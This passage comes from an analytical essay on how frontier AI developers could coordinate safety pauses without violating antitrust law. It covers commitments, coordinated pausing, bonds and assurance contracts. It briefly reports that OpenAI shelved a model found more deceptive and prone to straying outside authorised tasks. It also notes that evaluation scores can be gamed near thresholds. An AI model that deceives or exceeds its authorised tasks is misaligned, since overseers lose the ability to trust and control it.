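Guidance would be the quickest to issue and help most with joint testing and incident reports. The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed to be lawful. One covered competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. Felstead notes that frontier developers would probably be too large and too few to qualify, so new guidance would need a zone designed for AI safety.

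Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may answer that it intends to sue, that it doesn't, or that it won't state its intentions. Even a favourable answer describes only its present intention. Just Security warns that reviews often take months, which may be too slow for a newly discovered danger. Reviews are better suited to a standing agreement that developers negotiate before they need it.

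The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses rather than triple that amount. But the law protects only projects under a contract, and it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Developers could then defend a pause in court, though the Professional Engineers precedent would still make it hard to win on safety grounds unless Congress addressed that too.

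A narrow exemption like the one in the U.S. Senate bill gives stronger protection, because companies win if they prove they met its conditions. Congress has passed a similar exemption before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and 20 months later Congress turned that position into an exemption. Waiting that long for an AI exemption would be harmful because AI is advancing quickly. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would grow 32-fold in 20 months.

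A mandate solves the problem most completely, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's proposed waiting period would have this advantage if Congress enacted it. Felstead calls a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

The President may also have an existing legal tool in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies to support national defence and can shield the participants from antitrust liability. Felstead leaves its use for AI safety to future research. Given Trump's response in September, the main obstacle may be political rather than legal.

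European law has a similar prohibition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (not Article 101 of the AI Act) forbids agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting production or technical development. But it allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains.

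The European Commission has both allowed and punished agreements between competitors. In 1999 it let manufacturers agree to stop making their least energy-efficient washing machines. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition on cleaner diesel technology. An American antitrust exemption would not protect AI developers in Europe, where they would have to show that their pause was more like the washing machine agreement.

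### Do developers need an exemption?

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The argument is convincing for joint testing and most exchanges of safety research, but much less so for a binding slowdown with penalties, which could fall under the per se rule.

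Opponents of an exemption fear that the largest companies would use safety to protect their position. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers, accepts that AI could escape human control but objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The concern is reasonable, because two leaders that slow down together can save money without either falling behind the other.

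However, a pause that binds only the leading companies is a poor way to keep competitors out, since everyone else can use the time to catch up. The danger of shutting out competitors is greater if the leading companies also win regulations that burden smaller rivals. Ferguson was suspicious of companies that ask for both the pause and the regulations.

Supporters of a defined safe harbour want to protect only cooperation that meets stated conditions. Felstead rejects a general exemption for AI companies and thinks scepticism about agreements between competitors is well founded. In Just Security, people at the Law Reform Institute support the Senate bill and argue that agency guidance alone would leave companies open to private lawsuits and claims under state law. The institute advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral judges of its safeguards. Their claim that abuse would be "highly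 unlikely" depends on how strictly courts would apply the exclusive-purpose test.

The case for new legislation is strongest for the agreements that would do most to stop a race. Guidance may be enough if developers need only to compare test results, but agreeing to enforceable penalties would expose them to a large legal risk unless they had an exemption or a mandate.

### Separating safety coordination from collusion

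A cartel profits from restricting competition, whereas a safety agreement should restrict it only as much as needed to reduce a danger. Several conditions would help a court or regulator tell them apart. Some come from Felstead's proposals and the Senate bill, and others follow from the ways an agreement could go wrong.

- A specific danger triggers the restriction, and a defined test ends it. The agreement also expires unless its members show that the danger remains.
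- The restriction applies only to the dangerous work. Members keep competing on price, customers and every product within the limit.
- Independent evaluators tell rivals only whether each member has complied, as in the monitoring scheme described earlier. Members don't exchange release dates, prices or business plans.
- The government receives the full terms in advance and can challenge them.
- Any developer can join on the same terms, and members don't pressure suppliers or customers to avoid outsiders.

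Members could also commit the money they save to safety research. If a slowdown saved each developer $5 billion on computing power and each spent all of it on safety research, it would be harder to argue that they slowed down to save money. The developers should not agree to pass the savings on through lower prices, because competitors are not allowed to fix prices jointly, even low ones.

These conditions would not make an agreement lawful under current US law, but they could guide the agencies or Congress in writing a safe harbour. They would also make abuse easier to spot. If members raised prices during a pause, or kept the limit after their models had passed the tests, they might be running a cartel. An agreement could also fail by being too weak, if lawyers made it so vague that nobody could identify a breach. The companies would then be taking some legal risk for a promise that did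 nothing to stop the race.

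## Writing a joint commitment that others will join

Members can recognise a breach of an agreement only if its terms specify whom it binds, what it limits, what starts and ends the limit, who decides, and what the penalty for a breach is. Terms strict enough to stop developers from racing can also deter them from joining. Developers have to choose what kind of promise to make before working out these details, because some kinds are much riskier for whoever makes them first.

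### Four kinds of promise

A developer can promise to hold back no matter what its rivals do. In the running example, the developer then gets nothing if its rival races, and the rival earns more by racing than by holding back.

Such a promise can still spread if companies give up little by following it. Amodei asks people who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to go faster too.

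Anthropic's policy shows how hard an unconditional promise is to keep. In 2024, the company was committed to pausing deployment and development whenever its safety standards required it, according to a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped that general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and keeps a narrower commitment to delay that depends partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

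In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if its model has a certain capability, which the primer calls a tripwire, it will delay its work until certain safeguards are in place. The primer's main example is a model that could guide a malicious amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer couldn't do both, it shouldn't keep the model at all.

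Developers that disagree about the danger can both accept a commitment to pause if a tripwire is reached. Suppose a pause would cost each of them $20 billion. A sceptic that sees a 5% chance of reaching the tripwire expects to pay $1 billion. A developer that sees an 80% chance expects to pay $16 billion, but it also expects the pause to protect it.

But the sceptic's expected loss is low only until a model reaches the tripwire. The sceptic then faces the full loss of 2 units and may want to rewrite its policy. Developers should therefore agree on penalties early, while some of them still think they will never have to pause.

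A developer can also promise to hold back only if its rivals do. In June 2026, as Felstead recounts, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if its closest rivals verifiably did so too. If the rival refuses, the developer keeps racing and gets 3 instead of 0, so it loses nothing by offering. But the temptation is still 2, so once both developers are holding back, either can gain by cheating unless it expects a penalty.

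Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting, if each developer will stop only after it has seen the others stop. A common start date helps, provided inspectors are in place by then. Anthropic's statement doesn't include a start date or specify how many rivals must join or what would count as verification. It also uses the phrase "we expect", which is a weaker commitment than "we will".

A formal agreement can supply those details and a penalty, at the price of the legal risks described in the last section.

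| Form | Payoff if the rival refuses to join | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | 0 | The rival gains by racing |
| If-then commitment made alone | 3 before the tripwire, 0 after it | The developer may rewrite it when it becomes costly |
| Conditional statement | 3 | Everyone may wait, and cheating still pays |
| Formal agreement with a penalty | 3 | It may be illegal without an exemption |

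### A pause that spreads from one developer to the rest

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett combined the if-then form with coordination between rivals in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
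4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet defined safety thresholds.

The scheme differs from a company's own policy in that rivals pause too. In the running example, a developer that stops alone after a failed test gets 0. If its rival stops as well, both get 6, so the developer has much less reason to hide the failure.

Because of the same step, a company that has fallen behind might welcome any failed test that stops the leader, and one careless company could repeatedly halt everyone. The definition of a "similar" model therefore matters. If it is too narrow, rivals can carry on by changing a detail of their design, and if it is too broad, safe work stops too. If members argue about the definition after every failed test, it is too vague to rely on.

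Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | The developer ignores the pressure or doesn't publish the result |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | A court strikes it down |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Developers stop renewing the contract when the auditor is strict |
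| Legal requirement | The law requires tests and a pause | Lawmakers act too late or set the wrong tests |

Under voluntary pausing, a developer that carries on after failing a test risks only the loss of support from customers, employees and investors. A mutual auditor adds little to this penalty by itself, but it removes the developer's control over whether others hear about a failed test. The scheme is strongest when the auditor also decides when to run the tests, because a developer that chose the timing could avoid a pause by not testing the model it was most worried about.

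### Who signs and what they limit

Members of a small group can agree quickly and watch each other closely, but they leave more outsiders who could catch up. If the members are six months ahead of the best outsider and pause for four months, their lead could shrink to two months. A longer pause would need more members. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Amodei sees the same limit on how far democracies can slow down while China does not.

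Naming the members in the commitment is simple, but the list would soon be out of date. A rule that covers any company within, say, six months of the frontier would add newcomers as they caught up. If outsiders kept gaining on the members, or researchers left the members to join outsiders, the group would be too small.

Limits on release are the easiest to check, because anybody can see which products a company sells, but they allow the race to continue inside the companies. Limits on training and internal use restrict more of what companies do, but inspectors need much better access to check them.

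Anthropic has tried all of these limits on itself. It paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pretraining delay and the 14-day wait described earlier restrict its training and its internal use of new models. If an agreement covered release alone, a growing gap between what members use internally and what they sell would show that they were still racing internally.

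### What starts a pause and what ends it

A pause trigger that is too sensitive causes unnecessary pauses, and one that is not sensitive enough goes off too late. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs a developer $5 billion, and continuing with a dangerous model would cost it $100 billion on average. If pausing would prevent that loss, the developer should pause once it sees more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If the public would lose another $400 billion, the best cut-off for the developer and the public together is 1%. Developers that write their own trigger therefore have a reason to set it too high.

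Tests cannot measure the danger directly. In the weapons example, the most informative test would be to give amateurs the model and basic equipment and see whether they could build and release a weapon, but nobody can do that safely. Evaluators can run the experiment with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 they mostly used easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

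A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. Evaluators can also underestimate a model if they prompt it poorly or give it too few tools. The Carnegie Endowment primer proposes a buffer, with safeguards becoming mandatory when tests suggest a capability is near. If several developers reported scores just below the trigger, a designer should suspect that they were testing with that threshold in mind.

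A pause can end on a fixed date or when developers meet a condition. A fixed date makes joining easier because developers know how long the pause will last, but the danger may remain when the pause ends. A condition deals with the danger, but the pause could last for years if nobody knows how to meet it. Developers could combine the two by agreeing to resume when their models pass the required tests, or on a set date unless they decide to extend the pause.

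Companies that pause together also have to decide whether to resume together. If each company can restart when its own model is safe, it has a reason to do safety research quickly. If they all have to wait for the slowest, that company can keep the others from restarting. Restarting separately seems better, as long as an independent evaluator decides when each company can do so.

A pause may achieve less than its length suggests. Suppose a training run would take six months on a company's current chips. If the company pauses for three months and doubles its chips in the meantime, it can then finish the run in three months, on the same day as it would have without the pause. A surge in chip orders during a pause would be a warning sign, and an agreement could prevent companies from making up the lost time this way by limiting the size of the first run after the pause.

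### Who decides and what follows a breach

A company knows its own models best but has the most to lose from declaring one dangerous. OpenAI's safety policy pledges to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that line, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident had done so. OpenAI later paused some training, but the company itself decided what its policy required.

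Letting the members vote on a pause has different problems. A unanimity rule would let the company whose model failed block the pause, while a majority rule in a group of five would let three trailing companies stop the leader for commercial reasons. If votes consistently followed market position, the members would need an outside judge.

An independent body could judge more fairly if it had the skill and the authority. Felstead notes that Anthropic acknowledges that no institution has both yet. Until one does, members could agree in advance on a panel of evaluators and on what happens if the panel cannot decide in time. Pausing by default is safer, but it gives members a reason to delay a rival's review.

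An agreement also needs more than one response to a breach. Expulsion frees a company to race, so it is a weaker penalty than it sounds. If a late report and a secret training run led to the same penalty, members would either overlook small breaches or let the agreement collapse over them. Members could instead respond to a minor breach with more inspections and to a serious one with a large fine. The next section explains how deposits could guarantee payment.

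Without a formal sanction, a developer risks only its reputation. Losing that would have to cost it more than $20 billion on average to remove the temptation in the example. That is 1% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion, so a loss that large is possible, but only if investors punish racing rather than reward it.

Some investors may not mind restraint. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relays. This is only weak evidence, because it covers one morning and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

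### What developers have promised so far

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but signing it did not oblige anyone to pause. Felstead thinks no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would. Another reason, according to Amodei, is that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. On this view, a pause is worth more once researchers have useful work to do during it, which is an argument for triggering a pause based on models' capabilities.

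By contrast, many signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, work for the companies that would have to slow down. It now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan points out that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The statement may have led the developers to trust each other more, but in the running example trust makes no difference until racing carries a penalty.

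Amodei's essay of September 12 went further. It set out three steps:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as described earlier.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Everything that would limit speed depended on other companies or governments. Amodei added that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

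SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk replied, "Dario is right," according to Berkowitz. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Only Altman's reply included a specific step. He called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

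OpenAI brought in outside assessors two months later, though on narrower terms. This is some evidence that one company can spread a practice by example. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and it is too early to know whether rivals will copy Anthropic's more demanding measures.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company executives signed on September 29, has more signatories and more detail. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The two-page text calls for four layers of control:

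- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Some of these commitments now have deadlines. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors start.

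The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could meet every deadline and still develop AI as fast as it liked. But the Accord could help a later agreement to limit speed, because auditors already working at each company could check compliance.

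OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra applied to a particular product. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

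This shows that a company will sometimes give up a release even under competitive pressure. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, its rivals would also have had to pause work on similar models.

| Event | What anyone has to do | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Nothing | Nothing |
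| Employee statement, July 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anthropic's conditional statement | Nothing until rivals verifiably slow down | Criticism |
| Amodei's plan and the replies | Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators | Criticism |
| White House Accord | Six companies set up controls, audits and board oversight | Criticism, including from the White House |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing after the decision itself | Nothing |

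None of these statements sets a common limit on speed or a penalty for exceeding it. In the running example, the expected penalty for racing would still be close to zero.

### Two industries that tried to police themselves

The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt the program's codes for safety and pollution. But in the early years no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, so a company could neglect them and still benefit from the program's reputation.

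Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the scheme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They found no sign that members cut pollution faster than other companies, and some evidence that members cut it more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme.

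As shown earlier, an unconditional subsidy doesn't change the temptation to race. A good reputation doesn't change it either if members enjoy that reputation whether or not they keep their promises. Membership could make matters worse if it leads the public or the government to stop watching the members.

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends experts to inspect and rate each plant, and the operators' chief executives see how their plants compare. Operators had a strong reason to care about each other's conduct, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down.

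*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, shows that pressure from other companies had its full effect at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania only after the regulator had acted. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 1987, the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

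The comparison probably overstates what an AI institute could achieve. In the 1980s, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs would not lose its customers to a faster rival. Chemical companies compete for customers, as AI developers do.

The Accord is somewhere between the two schemes. Its outside auditors are an improvement on early Responsible Care, but no regulator is in place to act on what they find. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this can work. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it. Karpf also expects evaluators to be drawn towards better-paid jobs at the companies they examine. The clearest test of the Accord will come when an auditor reports a serious problem that would be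 expensive to fix. If the company released the model anyway and faced no consequences, the Accord would be working like Responsible Care.

### Limits that suit the leader

Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, because Anthropic did not delay its plans to go public. David Sacks made a similar charge in September, writing that unless OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to slow down without waiting for the government, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to control.

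OpenAI had already postponed its stock market listing when Sacks wrote. Since then it has shelved a model, and Anthropic has delayed training its next one, though it is hard to tell how much the companies lost by these decisions. But Anthropic's change to its pause policy in February supports Karpf's point that a company can revise its promises when they become inconvenient.

A limit that favours the leader is unfair, and it also creates a practical problem. Suppose one developer in the running example is slightly ahead and each would still get 8 by racing alone. How they write the limit determines how they share the 12 units that mutual restraint is worth.

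| Limit | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Expected penalty needed to remove both temptations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the gains equally | 6 | 6 | Above 2 |
| Slows both equally, so the leader stays ahead | 7 | 5 | Above 3 |
| Sets one capability ceiling, so the follower catches up | 5.5 | 6.5 | Above 2.5 |

If the leader takes one more unit for itself, the follower's temptation rises by one unit, and the agreement needs another $10 billion of expected penalty to hold. A leader that wants others to join therefore has a selfish reason to offer them better terms.

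Companies could draft the terms before they know who will be ahead when the limit takes effect. Each could then ask whether it would accept those terms if it were in second place. If a company supported a limit only while it was winning, its rivals would have good reason not to join.

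## Assurance contracts, bonds and escrowed penalties

A developer might refuse to sign even a fair agreement because it fears that its rivals won't sign, or it might sign and then race because it gains from cheating. These two problems need different remedies.

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, which removes the fear of holding back alone. Suppose the two developers in the running example can sign a pledge to hold back that takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs alone can keep racing and gets 3, the same as if it had refused, so signing is safe.

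But as with the conditional promises described earlier, the temptation to race is still 2 once the pledge takes effect. Without a penalty, both developers race and get 3 each, just as they would with no pledge.

A bond is money or another asset that a developer deposits in advance and loses if somebody proves it broke the agreement. It can remove the gain from cheating. If the bond creates an expected penalty above 3, each signer does best by holding back, whatever the other does, and both get 6.

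*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains assurance contracts using the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. A resident who helps gets 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 in wasted effort if they don't. A resident who stays at home gets 950 if the others build the dike and 0 if they don't. The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by promising that work will start only if enough people turn up. But a resident still gets 50 more by staying at home when the others build, so the mayor must promise that work will start only if everyone helps.

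An AI agreement also needs the bond because a developer that signs a pledge can still race in secret, whereas the mayor can see who is carrying sandbags.

### Five developers and a threshold of four

With more than two developers, somebody has to decide how many signatures make the pledge binding. Suppose there are five developers and the pledge needs four signatures. Assume also that the bonds are large enough to make every signer hold back, which separates the question of joining from that of cheating. Without an agreement, each developer gets 3. If all five sign, each gets 6. If only four sign, each signer gets 4 and the outsider gets 8.

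| Other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 3 | 3 |
| Three | 4 | 3 |
| Four | 6 | 8 |

A developer whose signature would complete the agreement should sign, since 4 is better than 3. But once four have signed, the fifth does better by staying out and racing, so every developer would like to be the fifth. McEvoy explains in *Not it* that people in this position should, in theory, try to be among the first to opt out, which forces the others to bear the burden. An AI company could do this by announcing early that it will never sign.

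Requiring all five signatures stops this free-riding, because a developer that refuses then gets 3 instead of 6. In McEvoy's (2008) experiment on voluntary coalitions, contributions to a shared good rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everybody joined.

However, requiring unanimity gives each developer a veto. A developer that thinks the danger is slight can block the agreement for everyone. Even one that wants the agreement can pretend to be unwilling and demand payment, since its signature is worth $30 billion to each of the other four. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of being willing to sign, all five will be willing only 59% of the time, while at least four will be willing 92% of the time.

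A designer could keep the threshold at four and give the fifth developer a reason to join. Tabarrok shows that if only signers can use the shared good, everyone who values it above its price signs, regardless of the threshold. In the example, members-only benefits, such as joint testing facilities, would have to be worth more than 2 units to the fifth developer.

### Paying signers if the agreement fails

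A developer that signs usually has to pay lawyers and may annoy its investors. If it expects its rivals to refuse, even a small drawback is a reason not to sign, and its rivals can reason the same way. Tabarrok points out that this makes pessimism self-fulfilling.

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays those who signed if too few sign. Suppose a foundation or government offers the two developers in the running example such a contract, with a bonus of 0.1 units ($1 billion) that exceeds the cost of signing.

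- If the other developer signs, signing is worth 6 before costs and refusing is worth 3.
- If the other developer refuses, signing is worth 3.1 before costs and refusing is worth 3.

Signing is now the better choice in both cases, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. If both developers follow this reasoning, both sign and the sponsor never pays the bonus.

The bonus doesn't stop free-riding when the threshold is below full participation. Tabarrok finds that exactly the required number sign and the rest stay out. In the five-developer example, the bonus would help bring in the first four but not the fifth.

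The sponsor can also misjudge how much the developers want an agreement. Suppose each thinks mutual restraint is worth only 2, less than the 3 it gets from racing. Neither wants the pledge to take effect, but either would sign if it expected the other to refuse. If one signs and the other refuses, the sponsor pays the signer a $1 billion bonus without getting an agreement. The two developers could even arrange this and split the bonus.

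Private information makes such mistakes likely. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that person knows it. With a large group, the contract that maximizes the sponsor's profit succeeds only about half the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives this as a reason to doubt that these contracts can raise much money, since it is hard to find many people who definitely value a good above some minimum. A sponsor could study a handful of AI developers more closely than a large population, but each developer would have a reason to understate how much it wanted the agreement.

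### Experiments with refund bonuses

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested the idea with groups of ten students. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and everyone could see the contributions as they arrived. Each student had a private value for the project, between 20 and 100, and received that amount if the group reached the target, even if they had contributed nothing. If the group missed the target, the students got their money back, in some cases with a 20% bonus.

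| Bonus if the group fails | Projects funded | Success rate | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% on all contributions | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% on contributions in the first minute | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, with no statistically significant difference between them. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered. When the bonus covered the full two minutes, many students waited until the last few seconds to contribute, and some groups narrowly missed the target. Cason and colleagues found that restricting the bonus to early contributions also saved money on failed projects. A sponsor of an AI agreement could copy this by paying only developers that sign well before the final deadline.

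Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment by the same three economists that is closer to the five-developer problem. Owners decided whether to sell assets to a project that needed several of them, and an owner could earn more by holding out if enough others sold. With a bonus for willing sellers if the project failed, owners made 35% more sales in the second half of the sessions than without it. The project also reached its threshold nearly twice as often.

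The bonus may matter more than the refund. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised average contributions only weakly, so an ordinary assurance contract might attract fewer signatures than the theory suggests.

These experiments are evidence only about joining, because the students could not pledge money and then withhold it. The stakes were also tiny next to an AI company's. Students in the 2021 experiment earned about $26 each.

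### A deposit in place of a court

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, combine the threshold with a penalty. Their mechanism is for groups that no common authority can punish, such as the countries in a climate agreement:

1. Each party chooses whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution.
2. If anyone doesn't pay, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody is bound.
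3. If everyone pays, the institution returns each deposit only if that party keeps its promise.

The deposit has to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose a country gets 40 cents of benefit from each dollar it spends on cutting pollution. It gains 60 cents by keeping the dollar, so its deposit has to be more than 60 cents for each dollar it promised.

An institution that already holds a party's deposit can punish cheating by keeping the money, whereas a court has to collect its fine. Gerber and Wichardt add that the parties can be required to prove that they complied, because they are asking for a refund. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that a penalty must be large enough to deter cheating and that somebody must impose it. A deposit makes the penalty easier to impose.

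If a party expects others to refuse to pay their deposits, its own deposit changes nothing, so universal refusal is an equilibrium alongside universal payment. Without a fee, that party loses nothing by paying anyway, but if the institution keeps even a small part of each deposit, the party does better by refusing too. A refund bonus larger than the fee would remove the bad equilibrium. Gerber and Wichardt (2013), in *On the Private Provision of Intertemporal Public Goods with Stock Effects*, also acknowledge that their original design may need prohibitively large deposits when a problem lasts for many periods, and they propose a version with smaller ones. They also suggest dividing a large promise into steps and reusing the deposit after each one.

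*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested a deposit mechanism in the laboratory. Groups achieved nearly all the possible gains when an agreement required everyone to join, but the mechanism was far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when only some had to join. This favours requiring unanimity among a small group of developers that all want an agreement. The result is less encouraging if one of them is determined to stay out.

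### How large the bond has to be

A bond of B units creates an expected penalty of q × B, where q is the probability that a developer that races will lose its bond. For that to happen, the racing must be detected and proved, and someone must decide to take the money. As before, the expected penalty must exceed 2 to make mutual restraint an equilibrium and 3 to make trust unnecessary.

| Chance that a racer loses its bond | Bond that makes restraint an equilibrium | Bond that makes restraint best regardless |
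|---|---|---|
| 90% | Above $22 billion | Above $33 billion |
| 75% | Above $27 billion | Above $40 billion |
| 50% | Above $40 billion | Above $60 billion |
| 25% | Above $80 billion | Above $120 billion |

Other penalties reduce the size of the bond needed. In the earlier example, a developer's liability for a $1 trillion disaster added an expected penalty of 1 unit. With that liability and a 50% chance of losing the bond, the two minimum bonds would fall from $40 billion and $60 billion to $20 billion and $40 billion.

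The table assumes that honest developers always get their money back. Suppose instead that an evaluator's mistake costs an honest developer its bond 5% of the time. With a bond of 6 units, an honest developer expects to lose 0.3 units and a racer expects to lose 3. If p is the probability that the other developer holds back:

- Restraint is worth 6p − 0.3.
- Racing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) − 3, which simplifies to 5p.
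- Restraint is the better choice when p is above 0.3.

So the mistakes raise the trust threshold from zero to 30%. Raising the bond to about 6.7 units would bring the threshold back to zero, but an honest developer would then expect to lose slightly more. A bond deters racing only to the extent that a racer is more likely than an honest developer to lose it. If both had a 50% chance of losing it, no bond would be large enough.

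The deposit also ties up capital. Suppose a company pays 8% a year for its capital and the deposit earns 4%. A $60 billion bond then costs it $2.4 billion a year. Over three years, that is 0.72 units, and the risk of a mistake adds 0.3, so mutual restraint is worth 4.98 instead of 6. That is still well above the 3 from mutual racing.

The cost of capital affects the decision to sign, but not the choice between restraint and racing afterwards, since a racer pays it too. If detection were so poor that the bond had to be $120 billion, an honest developer would lose about 2 units over three years, or two-thirds of what it gains from the agreement. Better inspections would therefore deter cheating and also make joining cheaper, because the bond could be smaller.

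### Who should get the money

The custodian could destroy a forfeited bond or pay it to the developer that held back. Either way, a developer that races loses the same amount, so the minimum bond needed to make mutual restraint an equilibrium is the same. With a 50% chance of detection, that minimum is 4 units.

Compensation helps more when a developer fears being the only one to hold back. With a bond of 5 units, it expects to receive 2.5 units if the other developer races. If the custodian destroys both bonds when both race, racing in that case is worth only 0.5 units. A developer then does best to hold back whatever its rival does. Without compensation, it would need to believe its rival was more than 50% likely to hold back before doing so itself.

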